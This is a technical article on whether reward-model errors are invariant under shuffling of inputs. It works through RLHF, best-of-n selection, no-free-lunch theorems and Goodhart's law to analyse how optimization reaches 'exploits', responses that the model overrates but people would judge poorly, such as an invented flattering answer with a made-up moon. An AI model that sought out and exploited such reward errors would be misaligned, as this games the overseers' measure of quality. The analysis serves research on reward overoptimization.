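# Are learned reward-model errors invariant under permutation of inputs?

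## Reward models, their errors and the question of shuffling

A reward model is trained to predict how people would judge a response to a prompt, and it gives that prediction as a numerical score. Developers use reward models for qualities they cannot write a test for, such as clarity or tact. People can usually tell which of two replies is clearer, so developers collect many such choices and train a model to predict them. The model can then score far more responses than anyone could read. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method of that name, or RLHF, as having three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF became well known through the release of ChatGPT.

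A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, so any process that selects for high scores will tend to pick overrated ones. How soon it reaches a badly overrated response depends on how the errors are spread across the possible responses. They might be scattered, so that finding one doesn't help to find the next, or they might correlate with something a search can detect and follow, such as response length. Probability theory makes the first case exact by treating the errors as a random function whose distribution stays the same when its values are shuffled among the inputs. Both theory and measurement are needed to determine whether the errors of real reward models fit that description.

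### Training on pairs of responses

The training data consists of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Annotators could instead rate each response from 1 to 5, but according to Lambert, the common practice is to train on comparisons. Developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, the score.

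To connect scores with choices, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call a prompt together with one response to it an input. Let a be the input with the preferred response and b the input with the same prompt and the rejected response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers a is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training then adjusts the model to make this loss small, on average, over all the labelled pairs:

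loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

If the preferred response scores three points higher, the loss is about 0.05 and training changes little, but if it scores three points lower, the loss is about 3.05 and the correction is large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would not change any predicted choice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons can therefore determine the true reward only up to a shift for each prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt need not mean the same thing as a score of 4 on another.

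The labels are also noisy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated annotators who chose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from those of a judge who always picked the better response. A single label is therefore weak evidence of which response is better, so the reward model has to pool many labels. It must also generalize from the responses in its training data to the far larger number outside it.

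### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n, which draws n responses from a fixed language model, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it as a simple though inefficient way of optimizing against a reward model, and Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, stress how much weight the method puts on the top of the score range. With n = 64, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. A reward model that is accurate on the average response can therefore still do badly in best-of-n if its few large errors are among the highest scores.

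In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model, so earlier scores influence later responses, whereas in best-of-n the scores don't affect which responses are drawn.

Left to run, this process can drift into repetition or nonsense that happens to score well. Most RLHF implementations therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize the average of

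r(x) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. A larger β penalizes this movement more. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal new model's probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescaled. One extra point of score multiplies a response's probability relative to other responses by about 7 when β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

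Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, which researchers usually calculate as log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, it is about 5.9. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human judges found responses from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality at the same average score, although reinforcement learning had produced a larger KL divergence from the starting model.

### Score, true reward, error and exploit

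A reward model gives each input x a score r(x). The true reward t(x) is the human judgment that the model is meant to predict. The error is e(x) = r(x) − t(x), so a positive error means that the model overrates the response. An exploit is an input with a high score and a low true reward.

Suppose a user writes that Mars has three moons and asks for their names. Mars has two, Phobos and Deimos. The table gives invented numbers for six responses. Comparisons don't determine a zero point for r or t, and subtracting one from the other requires choosing one, so both are set to average zero over the six responses.

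| | Response | True reward t(x) | Error e(x) | Score r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrects the user and names both moons, in one sentence | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | Corrects the user and names both moons, with three paragraphs of background | 1.5 | +0.4 | 1.9 |
| C | Names both moons and passes over the mistake | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| D | Declines to answer | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| E | Praises the question and describes three moons at length | −1.5 | +3.6 | 2.1 |
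| F | Names three moons, one of them made up, in one line | −2.0 | −1.4 | −3.4 |

Response E is an exploit. It has the highest score of the six, so best-of-6 would return it if these were the six draws. Its lead of 0.7 over A implies that 67% of judges would prefer E to A, but the true rewards imply that only 3% would. Since r(x) = t(x) + e(x), a point of error counts as much as a point of true reward, both in best-of-n and in the exponential formula for reinforcement learning.

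The other errors do less damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified form of reinforcement learning and sort errors by their effect on the true reward. A response that scores below the model's starting average generally gains no probability, so underrating F, which was already a bad answer, hardly matters. Underrating C might even help. Training can stall for a long time around a mediocre answer that the model already writes often, and a score that is too low steers training away from it.

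Defining an exploit requires thresholds for a high score and a low true reward, and researchers choose them to suit the experiment. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition in its simulations, in which an attack succeeds if the response scores above the average for the starting model while its true reward, as measured by a stand-in, falls more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average. For the table, a score above 1 and a true reward below −1 are enough, and only E meets both conditions.

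### The gold reward

Nobody has the column of true rewards. A comparison gives noisy evidence about the difference between two of its entries, and human comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. To evaluate their reward models, Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, or more than a million responses. At a dollar each, one human judgment per response would have cost over a million dollars, and one person's judgment does not establish how people in general would judge a response. Mechanical checks only partly solve this problem. Shang and colleagues note that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete, and that automatic marking of mathematics usually skips the intermediate steps.

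Experimenters get around this with a gold reward, a stronger reward model or judge that stands in for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold model can score any response, so t(x), and therefore e(x), is available for every input in the experiment. Gao and colleagues also had to fix a zero point, which they did by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero.

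Aouad and colleagues repeated this setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the reward model because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a small model's failure to match a large one simulates the gap between a reward model and human preferences. Outside simulations, Bukharin and colleagues use human judges or large language models in place of the gold model.

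Because e(x) measures the distance between a reward model and the gold model, it misses any error the two share, which matters for any study of how errors are arranged. If the gold model and a smaller model overrated long answers in the same way, the smaller model would show no error on them. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their reward models. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model from the Llama family and the others from the Qwen family, which probably reduces the problem, though models from different families can still have the same faults.

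### Shuffling the errors

Now take the six errors from the table, leave the true rewards where they are, and deal the errors out again at random. One result is this:

| | True reward t(x) | Shuffled error | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.5 | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | +3.6 | 4.1 |
| D | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| E | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| F | −2.0 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The errors are the same six numbers, so their average and spread have not changed. But best-of-6 now returns C, a passable answer, and the exploit no longer occurs. The two positive errors were on the two long responses in the first table, and in the second they are on C and D, which have nothing obvious in common. Before anyone had seen either table, was the second as likely as the first?

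If the answer is yes for this and every other shuffle, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method of choosing inputs finds large errors faster, on average, than blind search. Blind search tries new inputs in an order that uses neither past scores nor knowledge of the inputs. If the answer is no, a search that follows the pattern in the errors can find exploits sooner, perhaps much sooner.

Permutation invariance is a property of a probability distribution over error functions. Such a distribution is permutation-invariant, or exchangeable, if every error function has the same probability as each function obtained by shuffling its values among the inputs. It makes little sense to ask whether a single reward model's error function is invariant, because exchanging two different values produces a different function. Only a constant function stays the same under every exchange, and a constant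 error would be harmless, since it would shift all scores equally and leave every comparison unchanged.

For the table, this means that all 720 ways of assigning the six different errors to the six responses are equally likely. The large error of +3.6 falls on E or F, creating an exploit, in one third of these assignments. Both positive errors fall on the two long responses in one fifteenth of them, so that outcome would not be remarkable. With sixty responses, twenty of them long, and twenty positive errors, the chance that the positive errors fall on exactly the long responses is about one in four quadrillion. A large enough sample from one reward model can therefore be strong evidence against invariance, even though invariance is a property of the distribution.

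The distribution can represent either the accidents of training or what someone does not know. Training involves accidents because another sample of annotators or another random seed would have produced a reward model with different errors. Bukharin and colleagues, for instance, trained two reward models on the same simulated preferences with different seeds and used the gap between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead treats the true reward as random because the AI system that optimizes does not know it, and models the imperfect reward function as random too. Whether the distribution is invariant can depend on which of these it represents. If every training run yields a reward model that overrates long responses, the distribution over runs is not invariant. A person who knew only the responses'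 labels, A to F, could still regard all 720 deals as equally likely, but not after learning which responses were long.

Invariance is a common simplifying assumption in the theory of reward models, though it often isn't named. Gao and colleagues discuss a toy model in which the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the noise for every input comes from the same distribution, shuffling the noise across inputs changes no probabilities. Aouad and colleagues treat the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from one normal distribution, and the scaling law they derive from this fits their experiments closely. This makes the gold reward t(x) invariant, but not the errors, which differ between responses that appear in the training comparisons and responses that do not, because the labels carry no information about the second group.

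Gui and colleagues also begin with noise that is independent of the true reward, then caution that the errors of neural reward models may depend on the true reward and on the prompt. They then study the simplest such dependence, in which the spread of the noise varies with the true reward. If the spread is widest for poor responses, moving a very large error from a poor response to a good one produces a less probable table, and the errors can be shuffled freely only among responses of equal true reward.

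## When shuffling makes every search method equal

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns searches in which an unknown function gives each input a value and a method tries inputs one after another to find good values. For someone hunting exploits, the function could be a reward model's error e(x), and a good value would be a large positive error. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) gave the theorem its best-known form, which covers only the case where every possible function is equally likely. Later authors showed that the theorem holds for a distribution over functions exactly when that distribution is permutation-invariant.

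### The search model

Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of values. A search method tries inputs one at a time, without repeating any, and obtains the value of each. Each choice may depend on all the inputs and values so far. After m tries the method has produced a sequence of m values, and any measure of its performance must depend only on that sequence. For example, the measure could be the highest value so far or the number of tries before the first value above some threshold. Two methods tie if they have the same average performance on every such measure.

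Wolpert and Macready point out that digital computers meet both finiteness conditions, since they store a number in 32 or 64 bits. The model covers most general-purpose optimizers, including evolutionary algorithms and hill climbing. Each value they look up counts as one try, but computing time doesn't count. A hill climber that checks ten neighbours of its current input and moves to the best one has used ten tries.

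The model allows a method to use the content of the inputs. For example, it can try all the long responses first, or all the ones that flatter the user. But its only information about the particular function comes from the values it has obtained. A gradient would be extra information, because it indicates how the value would change at inputs the method has not tried.

The ban on repeats is less realistic, as many practical methods keep no record of which inputs they have tried. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, showed that the theorem fails without the ban. They treat a second visit to an input as a first visit to a copy of it. The copy must have the same value as the original, but shuffling the values freely could make the two differ. They also proved that trying inputs in random order without repeats does at least as well, on average, as a randomly chosen method that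 repeats inputs, if performance depends only on which distinct values the search has found. So methods that would otherwise tie can perform differently when repeats are allowed, but mostly because repeats waste tries, which a method can avoid by keeping a list of the inputs it has tried.

### All functions, then closed sets of functions

There are |Y|^|X| functions from X to Y. Wolpert and Macready proved that if all of them are equally likely, every search method has the same probability of producing any given sequence of values. For example, there are 16 functions from four inputs to the values 0 and 1. If a method tries input 1 and gets a 1, eight functions remain possible. For each of the other inputs, four of these functions give 0 and four give 1. Whichever input the method tries next, the chance of another 1 is one half, and this stays true until the inputs run out.

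A method that climbs towards higher values is therefore no better at finding the maximum than one that descends. Wolpert and Macready also concluded that if a method beats random search on some functions, it must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest. This conclusion gave the theorem its name.

Few people would assume that all functions are equally likely in a real problem. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when the functions in a smaller set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if it contains every reshuffling of each of its members.

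Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, illustrate this with the same 16 functions, which they number from f0 to f15. Six of them are enough here:

| Input | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

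The set {f1, f2, f4, f8} is closed. Each member has a single 1, and shuffling can only move it to another input, which gives another member. Adding f3 breaks closure, because swapping the values of inputs 2 and 3 turns f3 into f5, which is not in the set. To be closed again, the set would have to include all six functions that have two 1s.

Suppose a search aims to find an input with the value 1. On the closed set, any order of trying the inputs succeeds on the first try for one function, on the second for another, and so on, so the average is 2.5 tries. With f3 added and all five functions equally likely, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 takes 2.2 tries on average and the order 4, 3, 2, 1 takes 2.6, because adding f3 makes inputs 1 and 2 better places to look.

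In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tested all 24 fixed orders of four inputs on all 16 functions and recorded how soon each order reached the lowest value. The results agreed with the No Free Lunch theorem. Sroka then built new test sets by adding and subtracting the original functions, and some groups of orders did better than others on these sets.

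### Functions with the same histogram

The closure condition applies to sets whose members are equally likely. This is still too narrow for a theory of errors, because some error functions are surely more probable than others. The general version of the theorem allows the functions to have any probabilities. Igel and Toussaint first presented it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003), and Streeter proved it independently in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result* (2003). Rowe, Vose and Wright traced both halves of the theorem to earlier work, including Schumacher's 2000 doctoral thesis, in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009).

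The theorem uses histograms. A function's histogram counts how many inputs it sends to each value, so f1 has the histogram "three 0s, one 1". If two functions have the same histogram, some shuffle turns one into the other. For each value y, we can pair the inputs that the first function sends to y with those that the second sends to y, and no input is left over because the counts agree. Shuffling never changes a histogram, so the functions with a given histogram are exactly the reshufflings of any one of them. The 16 functions fall into five classes by histogram, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members.

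Write p(f) for the probability that f is the function the method faces. All search methods tie if and only if

p(f) = p(g) whenever f and g have the same histogram

Stated in terms of histograms, permutation invariance requires only that, given the histogram, every arrangement of the values is equally likely. It doesn't limit how probability is divided between histograms. The condition could still hold if someone were 90% sure that the function has exactly one 1, or knew exactly how many of a reward model's errors exceed two points.

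Independent draws from one distribution, like the noise in Gao and colleagues' toy model, meet the condition, but Igel and Toussaint stress that independence isn't necessary. For example, if a function is known to be constant but its level is unknown, its values are completely dependent on each other. The function still meets the condition because its histogram class has only one member.

### The proof

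We assume that functions with the same histogram are equally likely. We take one class of these functions, such as the four with a single 1, and run a search method on each function until it has tried every input.

1. Each run produces the same values in some order, because all the functions in the class have the same histogram.
2. Two different functions never produce the same sequence. The method begins at the same input for both, and as long as the values agree, it goes on to the same next input. If the values agreed to the end, the two functions would have the same value at every input and would be one function.
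3. The class has exactly as many functions as there are different orderings of the values, since each function is one way of laying the values out over the inputs. The method therefore produces every ordering exactly once.
4. The functions in the class are equally likely, so every ordering is equally likely as well, whichever method is running.

The same is true of every other class, and the probabilities of the classes don't depend on the method. Any given sequence of values, or of the first m values, therefore has the same probability under every method. So any performance measure that depends only on the sequence has the same average for every method. A method that makes random choices can be treated as a deterministic method picked at random, so its average is the same too.

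For the other direction, suppose that two functions f and g have the same histogram but different probabilities. Igel and Toussaint construct two methods that don't tie. Method A tries the inputs in some fixed order. Since g is a reshuffling of f, another fixed order gives the same sequence of values on g as A gives on f, and method B uses that order. A method scores 1 if its complete sequence of values is the one that A produces on f, and 0 otherwise. Method A scores 1 only when the function is f, so its average score is p(f). Method B scores 1 only when the function is g, so its average score is p(g). These averages differ by assumption, which completes the proof.

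Suppose, for example, that f1 has probability 0.4 and f2, f4 and f8 have 0.2 each. If A tries the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and B in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, then A has a 40% chance of getting the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 and B has a 20% chance. Methods also differ on a more natural measure, the average number of tries needed to find the 1. This is 2.2 for an order that begins with input 1 and 2.8 for an order that ends with it. None of these methods reacts to the values it obtains, so the differences come entirely from the order fixed in advance, which someone who knew the probabilities could choose well.

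The measure in the proof is artificial, though, because nobody optimizes for one exact sequence of values. Marshall and Hinton point out that the second half of the theorem therefore establishes only that, when invariance fails, at least one pair of methods differs on at least one measure. Streeter likewise says that such a failure doesn't show that any method outperforms random search, or that the measure is one people would use. The difference can also be tiny. If f1 had a probability of 25.3% and the other three had 24.9% each, the best order would find the 1 after 2.494 tries on average instead of 2.5. The size of the advantage depends on the size and form of the departure from invariance.

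### What the values so far can reveal

Streeter proved a second version of the condition that is often easier to check. All methods tie if and only if, after any possible series of tries, the chance of having a given value is the same for every untried input.

A search can still learn from the values it sees, but they don't help it choose which input to try next. Suppose the five functions in the closed set {f1, f2, f4, f8, f15} are equally likely, where f15 gives every input the value 1. If input 1 turns out to have the value 1, only f1 and f15 remain, and the chance of a 1 on the next try rises from two fifths to one half, whether the search tries input 2, 3 or 4.

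Streeter illustrates what accepting the condition implies with an example from genetic algorithms, which treat each candidate solution as a string of genes. Suppose a search has tried 1,000 strings that begin with one pattern and 1,000 that begin with another, and their average values are 0.7 and 0.3. If the search now tries one more string of each kind, someone who accepts invariance must expect neither to be more likely to have the higher value. The gap between the averages was an extreme coincidence and has no bearing on untried strings. Likewise, two strings that share 98% of their genes are no more likely to have similar values than two that share 2%.

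Most people would bet on the first pattern, and for many real problems they would be right to. Streeter's condition is equivalent to a tie, so anyone who would take that bet already rejects the theorem's premise for that problem.

### How long the search takes

If every method takes equally long on average, the time itself should be possible to calculate, and Igel and Toussaint give the formula. Call an input a target if its value is one that the search is looking for, and let n inputs be targets. Under invariance, the average number of tries up to and including the first target is

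(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

The formula follows from a symmetry. When the inputs are listed in the order the method tries them, the n targets divide the other |X| − n inputs into n + 1 stretches: one before the first target, one after the last, and one between each pair of neighbouring targets. All arrangements are equally likely, so the stretches have the same average length, (|X| − n)/(n + 1). The method reaches the first target one try after the first stretch ends, so adding 1 to this length gives the formula.

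With 1,000,000 inputs and 100 targets, the average is 1,000,001/101, or exactly 9,901 tries. This holds for a method that picks inputs blindly, one that starts with the longest, and an evolutionary algorithm that breeds new inputs from the best ones so far. The spread around the average is also the same for all three, and half of all searches succeed within about 6,900 tries. For a fixed number of inputs, only the number of targets affects these figures. With 200 targets the average falls to about 4,975, and with one it rises to just over 500,000.

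These figures give a baseline for experiments. If a method reliably finds targets in far fewer tries than the formula allows, either the function did not come from an invariant distribution or the method had information from outside the model.

### How rare closed sets are

Closed sets make up a tiny share of all sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted them. If a closed set contains one function, it must contain every function with the same histogram, so each closed set is a union of whole histogram classes. The number of classes is C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Each class is either in the set or out of it, which gives

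2^C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) − 1

closed sets, leaving out the empty one. The total number of non-empty sets of functions is 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1. For four inputs and two values there are five classes, and so 31 closed sets out of 65,535, or about one in 2,100. For eight inputs there are 511 out of roughly 10⁷⁷, a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (Igel and Toussaint print a share far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for this case, which doesn't follow from their formula.) They also show that if someone picks a probability distribution over functions at random, the chance that it meets the histogram condition is zero.

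Igel and Toussaint say that someone interested in only some of the possible functions can be nearly certain that the theorem doesn't apply, if that set of functions was chosen uniformly at random. Real problems don't arise that way, so this result doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies. Igel and Toussaint also ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice, which can't be answered by counting them.

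A condition can be rare among all possibilities and still nearly hold in practice. Of all the ways to divide probability among the six faces of a die, those that give each face exactly one sixth are vanishingly rare. Yet ordinary dice come very close, because a cube has no feature that favours one face over another. A search problem likewise depends on whether anything makes some inputs more likely than others to have high values. The rarity of exact fairness also doesn't tell us how far a die is from fair. A die that lands on six with probability 0.1667 instead of one sixth is not fair, but the difference is too small for a gambler to make a living from it.

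### A limit on steepness breaks closure

Igel and Toussaint therefore argue from structure rather than by counting. In most real problems, some inputs are neighbours. Two texts might be neighbours if they differ by one word, or two numbers if they differ by one. The argument needs only that some pairs of inputs are neighbours and some are not. The steepness of a function is the largest difference in value between any two neighbours, and its range is the difference between its highest and lowest values.

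Suppose that no function in a set jumps between neighbouring inputs by as much as the largest range found in the set. Then the set is not closed under shuffling. If we shuffle the values of the function with the largest range so that its highest and lowest land on neighbouring inputs, the new function has a jump as large as that range, so it can't belong to the set.

For example, suppose a set of functions on four inputs in a row contains only those whose values change by at most 1 from each input to the next. The set includes the function with values 0, 1, 2, 3. Swapping the second and fourth values gives 0, 3, 2, 1, which is excluded because it starts with a jump of 3. A searcher who knows the limit, is looking for a 3 and finds a 0 at the first input should skip the second, whose value can't be above 1, and look further along the row.

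The condition is weak because it rules out only the most extreme jump, and it is hard to think of a practical problem that would violate it. Inputs can count as neighbours even if a computer stores them very differently. For example, if bit strings stand for whole numbers, the strings for two adjacent numbers can be neighbours even if many of their bits differ. If inputs have several parts, the limit needs to apply to only one of them.

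A weak condition may also make very little difference to search, so proving that some structure exists is much easier than proving that a search can benefit from it. Igel and Toussaint show that limiting the number of local minima breaks closure too, where a local minimum is an input with a lower value than all its neighbours. With three-bit strings as inputs, neighbours that differ in one bit, and the values 0 and 1, there are 256 functions. Only two of them have the maximum of four local minima. Excluding those two breaks closure, but if the remaining 254 are equally likely, no method's chance of reaching a given goal can exceed another's by more than 2/254, or about 0.8 percentage points.

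Streeter reaches a similar result from program length. A function that spreads its values evenly over the inputs has an enormous number of reshufflings, and there are too few short programs to compute them all. With 32-byte inputs and one-byte values, a set limited to functions with short programs is not closed under reshuffling unless the limit is above about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Any function that a real computer evaluates has a far shorter program than that. But cryptographic hash functions also have short programs, and their designers try to make the outputs look random to anyone who searches them. So although a short program guarantees that the theorem fails in the strict sense, there may still be no practical way to find the pattern.

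### The dispute over continuous inputs

The results so far assume a finite number of inputs. In 2007, Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud argued that the theorem fails on continuous domains, such as all the real numbers between 0 and 1. Under their conditions, some methods always do better than others. Rowe and colleagues replied that the theorem is fundamentally about symmetry and doesn't need probability. They proved a version for inputs and values of any kind, in which methods perform equally well on a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. In their view, Auger and Teytaud had found a limit of the probabilistic framework.

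*Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) traced the disagreement to one condition, that the functions be measurable. Roughly, a function is measurable if the set of points where it exceeds any given level has a well-defined total length. Suppose a function is above some level on one part of the line and below it on another, and both parts have positive length. Some shuffle of the points moves the high values onto a set with no well-defined length. The shuffled function is not measurable, so a set of measurable functions that contains the original can't be closed under shuffling. The only exceptions are functions that are constant apart from a set of points with zero total length.

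Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) found in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum* that the two sides had been using different definitions. In their example, a random function independently assigns 0 or 1 to each point between 0 and 1. The two values are equally likely at every point except one, where 0 has probability two thirds. Practically any function from the points to {0, 1} can occur, so the set of functions is closed under shuffling and the methods tie in the sense of Rowe and colleagues. They don't tie in the probabilistic sense, because one point has different probabilities from the others. If that point is given the same probabilities as the rest, the methods tie in both senses, so a continuous domain doesn't by itself rule out a tie. But Alabert and colleagues also proved that if the random function must be measurable and have finite variance, the methods tie only when it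 is essentially constant.

The finite theorem is enough for text responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response can write about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different responses to a prompt. That is far more than any search could cover, but the number is finite, and so is the number of different scores a computer can store.

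## What invariance would mean for a reward model

Someone who searches with a reward model sees the score r(x) = t(x) + e(x), but can't determine the error e(x) without knowing the true reward t(x). The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a function whose values the searcher obtains, so applying it here requires deciding which values to shuffle. The shuffle can either move each input's score and true reward together or leave the true rewards in place and move only the errors.

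### Shuffling scores and true rewards together

We can treat the pair (r(x), t(x)) as the value of input x and assume that the distribution over functions from inputs to pairs is permutation-invariant. In the table of answers about Mars, for example, a permutation might give response C both E's score of 2.1 and E's true reward of −1.5. The theorem still applies because its values can be anything, including pairs. It also covers a searcher who reacts only to the scores. An input's pair determines whether it is an exploit, so every search method finds exploits equally fast on average.

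But under this assumption, every method would also be equally fast at finding good responses. Removing one comma from a clear, correct response would produce a string no more likely to be good than a random string of tokens. People can judge an answer by reading it, and language models write far better answers than random strings, so anyone who can read the responses should reject this assumption.

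### Shuffling only the errors

Suppose instead that the true reward can have any structure, and that the error function is permutation-invariant and independent of it. Even complete knowledge of t would then leave every arrangement of the same errors equally likely. It follows that a searcher can never tell which untried input has the largest expected error:

1. Imagine first a searcher who knows all of t. Each score reveals an error to this searcher, since e(x) = r(x) − t(x).
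2. Knowing t doesn't change the distribution of e, so this searcher faces an invariant function. By Streeter's version of the theorem, the error has the same distribution at every untried input, whatever errors have turned up so far.
3. A real searcher is unsure about t. But for each t that fits the scores so far, step 2 gives all untried inputs the same expected error.
4. The real searcher's expectation is a weighted average over these possibilities, and the weights are the same for every input. So for any two untried inputs x and x′,

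E[e(x) | scores so far] = E[e(x′) | scores so far]

The expected error can change during a search, but it changes by the same amount for every untried input. The six errors in the Mars table add up to zero. If a searcher knows t and the list of errors, and finds that response A has an error of +3.6, the expected error of each of the other five responses falls from 0 to −0.72.

The expected score of an untried input is its expected true reward plus this common amount, so ranking untried inputs by expected score gives the same order as ranking them by expected true reward. A guided search that tries more correct answers after earlier ones score well can raise the score much faster than blind search. But it does so by finding inputs with higher true reward, and it meets large errors no more often than blind search does.

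An exploit requires a low true reward as well as a large error, and a searcher can aim for the low true reward. Suppose that t and e each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that an exploit is an input with a score above 1 and a true reward below −1. About 0.14% of random inputs are exploits. If a searcher can recognize answers with a true reward just below −1, each of those answers is an exploit when its error is above about 2, which has a probability of 2.3%. This is about sixteen times better than blind search, and the advantage comes entirely from knowing which answers are bad. Optimizing the score instead favors good answers.

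Experiments with automatic checkers, which mark a response right or wrong, suggest that the arrangement of errors matters a great deal in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and calls an error random if, given the true reward, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When Lv and colleagues flipped the checker's verdicts on 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, a Llama model collapsed when random errors flipped 30% of the verdicts. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model learned to write the word, and the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Unlike a reward model's score, a checker's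 verdict can be wrong by at most one unit.

### Selecting among scored inputs

If nobody can deliberately target errors, a search finds large ones only by scoring many inputs and keeping the highest. In best-of-100 sampling, if the true reward t and the error e are independent and standard normal, the score t + e has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Since t and e contribute equally, the winner's expected true reward is 1.77, and the reward model overrates it by 1.77 on average, even though the average error over all inputs is zero. With an errorless reward model, the winner's expected true reward would be 2.51.

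Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses still does much more good than harm here. It reduces the chance of getting a response with below-average true reward from 1/2 to exactly 1/101. This is because, for a given score, the probability that the true reward is below average equals the probability that one more draw would score higher, and a 101st draw beats the best of the first 100 with probability 1/101. Drawing 10,000 responses instead of 100 raises the expected top score to 5.45, but half of that is still error.

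Knowledge of the true reward can improve the result without adding error. If a searcher samples 100 inputs from a group whose true rewards are known to be one point higher on average, with the same spread, the best one has an expected score of 4.55, and its expected error is still 1.77. Knowledge can also make selection favor larger errors. If the 100 inputs all have the same true reward, like rewordings of a single answer, the winner's expected error rises to 2.51. The errors in the sample are no larger than before, but the input with the highest score is now always the one with the largest error.

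### Rare, very large errors

Invariant errors can be of any size, whereas normal errors are rarely far from their average. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and the reward model is exact except on one input in 1,000, chosen without regard to content, which it overrates by 10 points. The expected true reward of the winner is about 1.5 for best-of-10, 2.3 for best-of-100 and 1.4 for best-of-1,000. Even if the sampling doesn't search for errors, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 draws has the 10-point error, and such an input wins whatever its true reward.

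El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring inputs shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. The result is worse if the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values far more common. When the goal lies between 0 and 1, its average among the selected inputs first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to its average over all inputs. This happens because a score can only become extreme through an extreme error, which is almost as likely on a bad input as on a good one. In the paper's plotted example, the standard deviation of the errors is only 1/256 that of the goal. The correlation between score and goal over all inputs is above 0.99999, so an ordinary accuracy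 test would not detect the problem.

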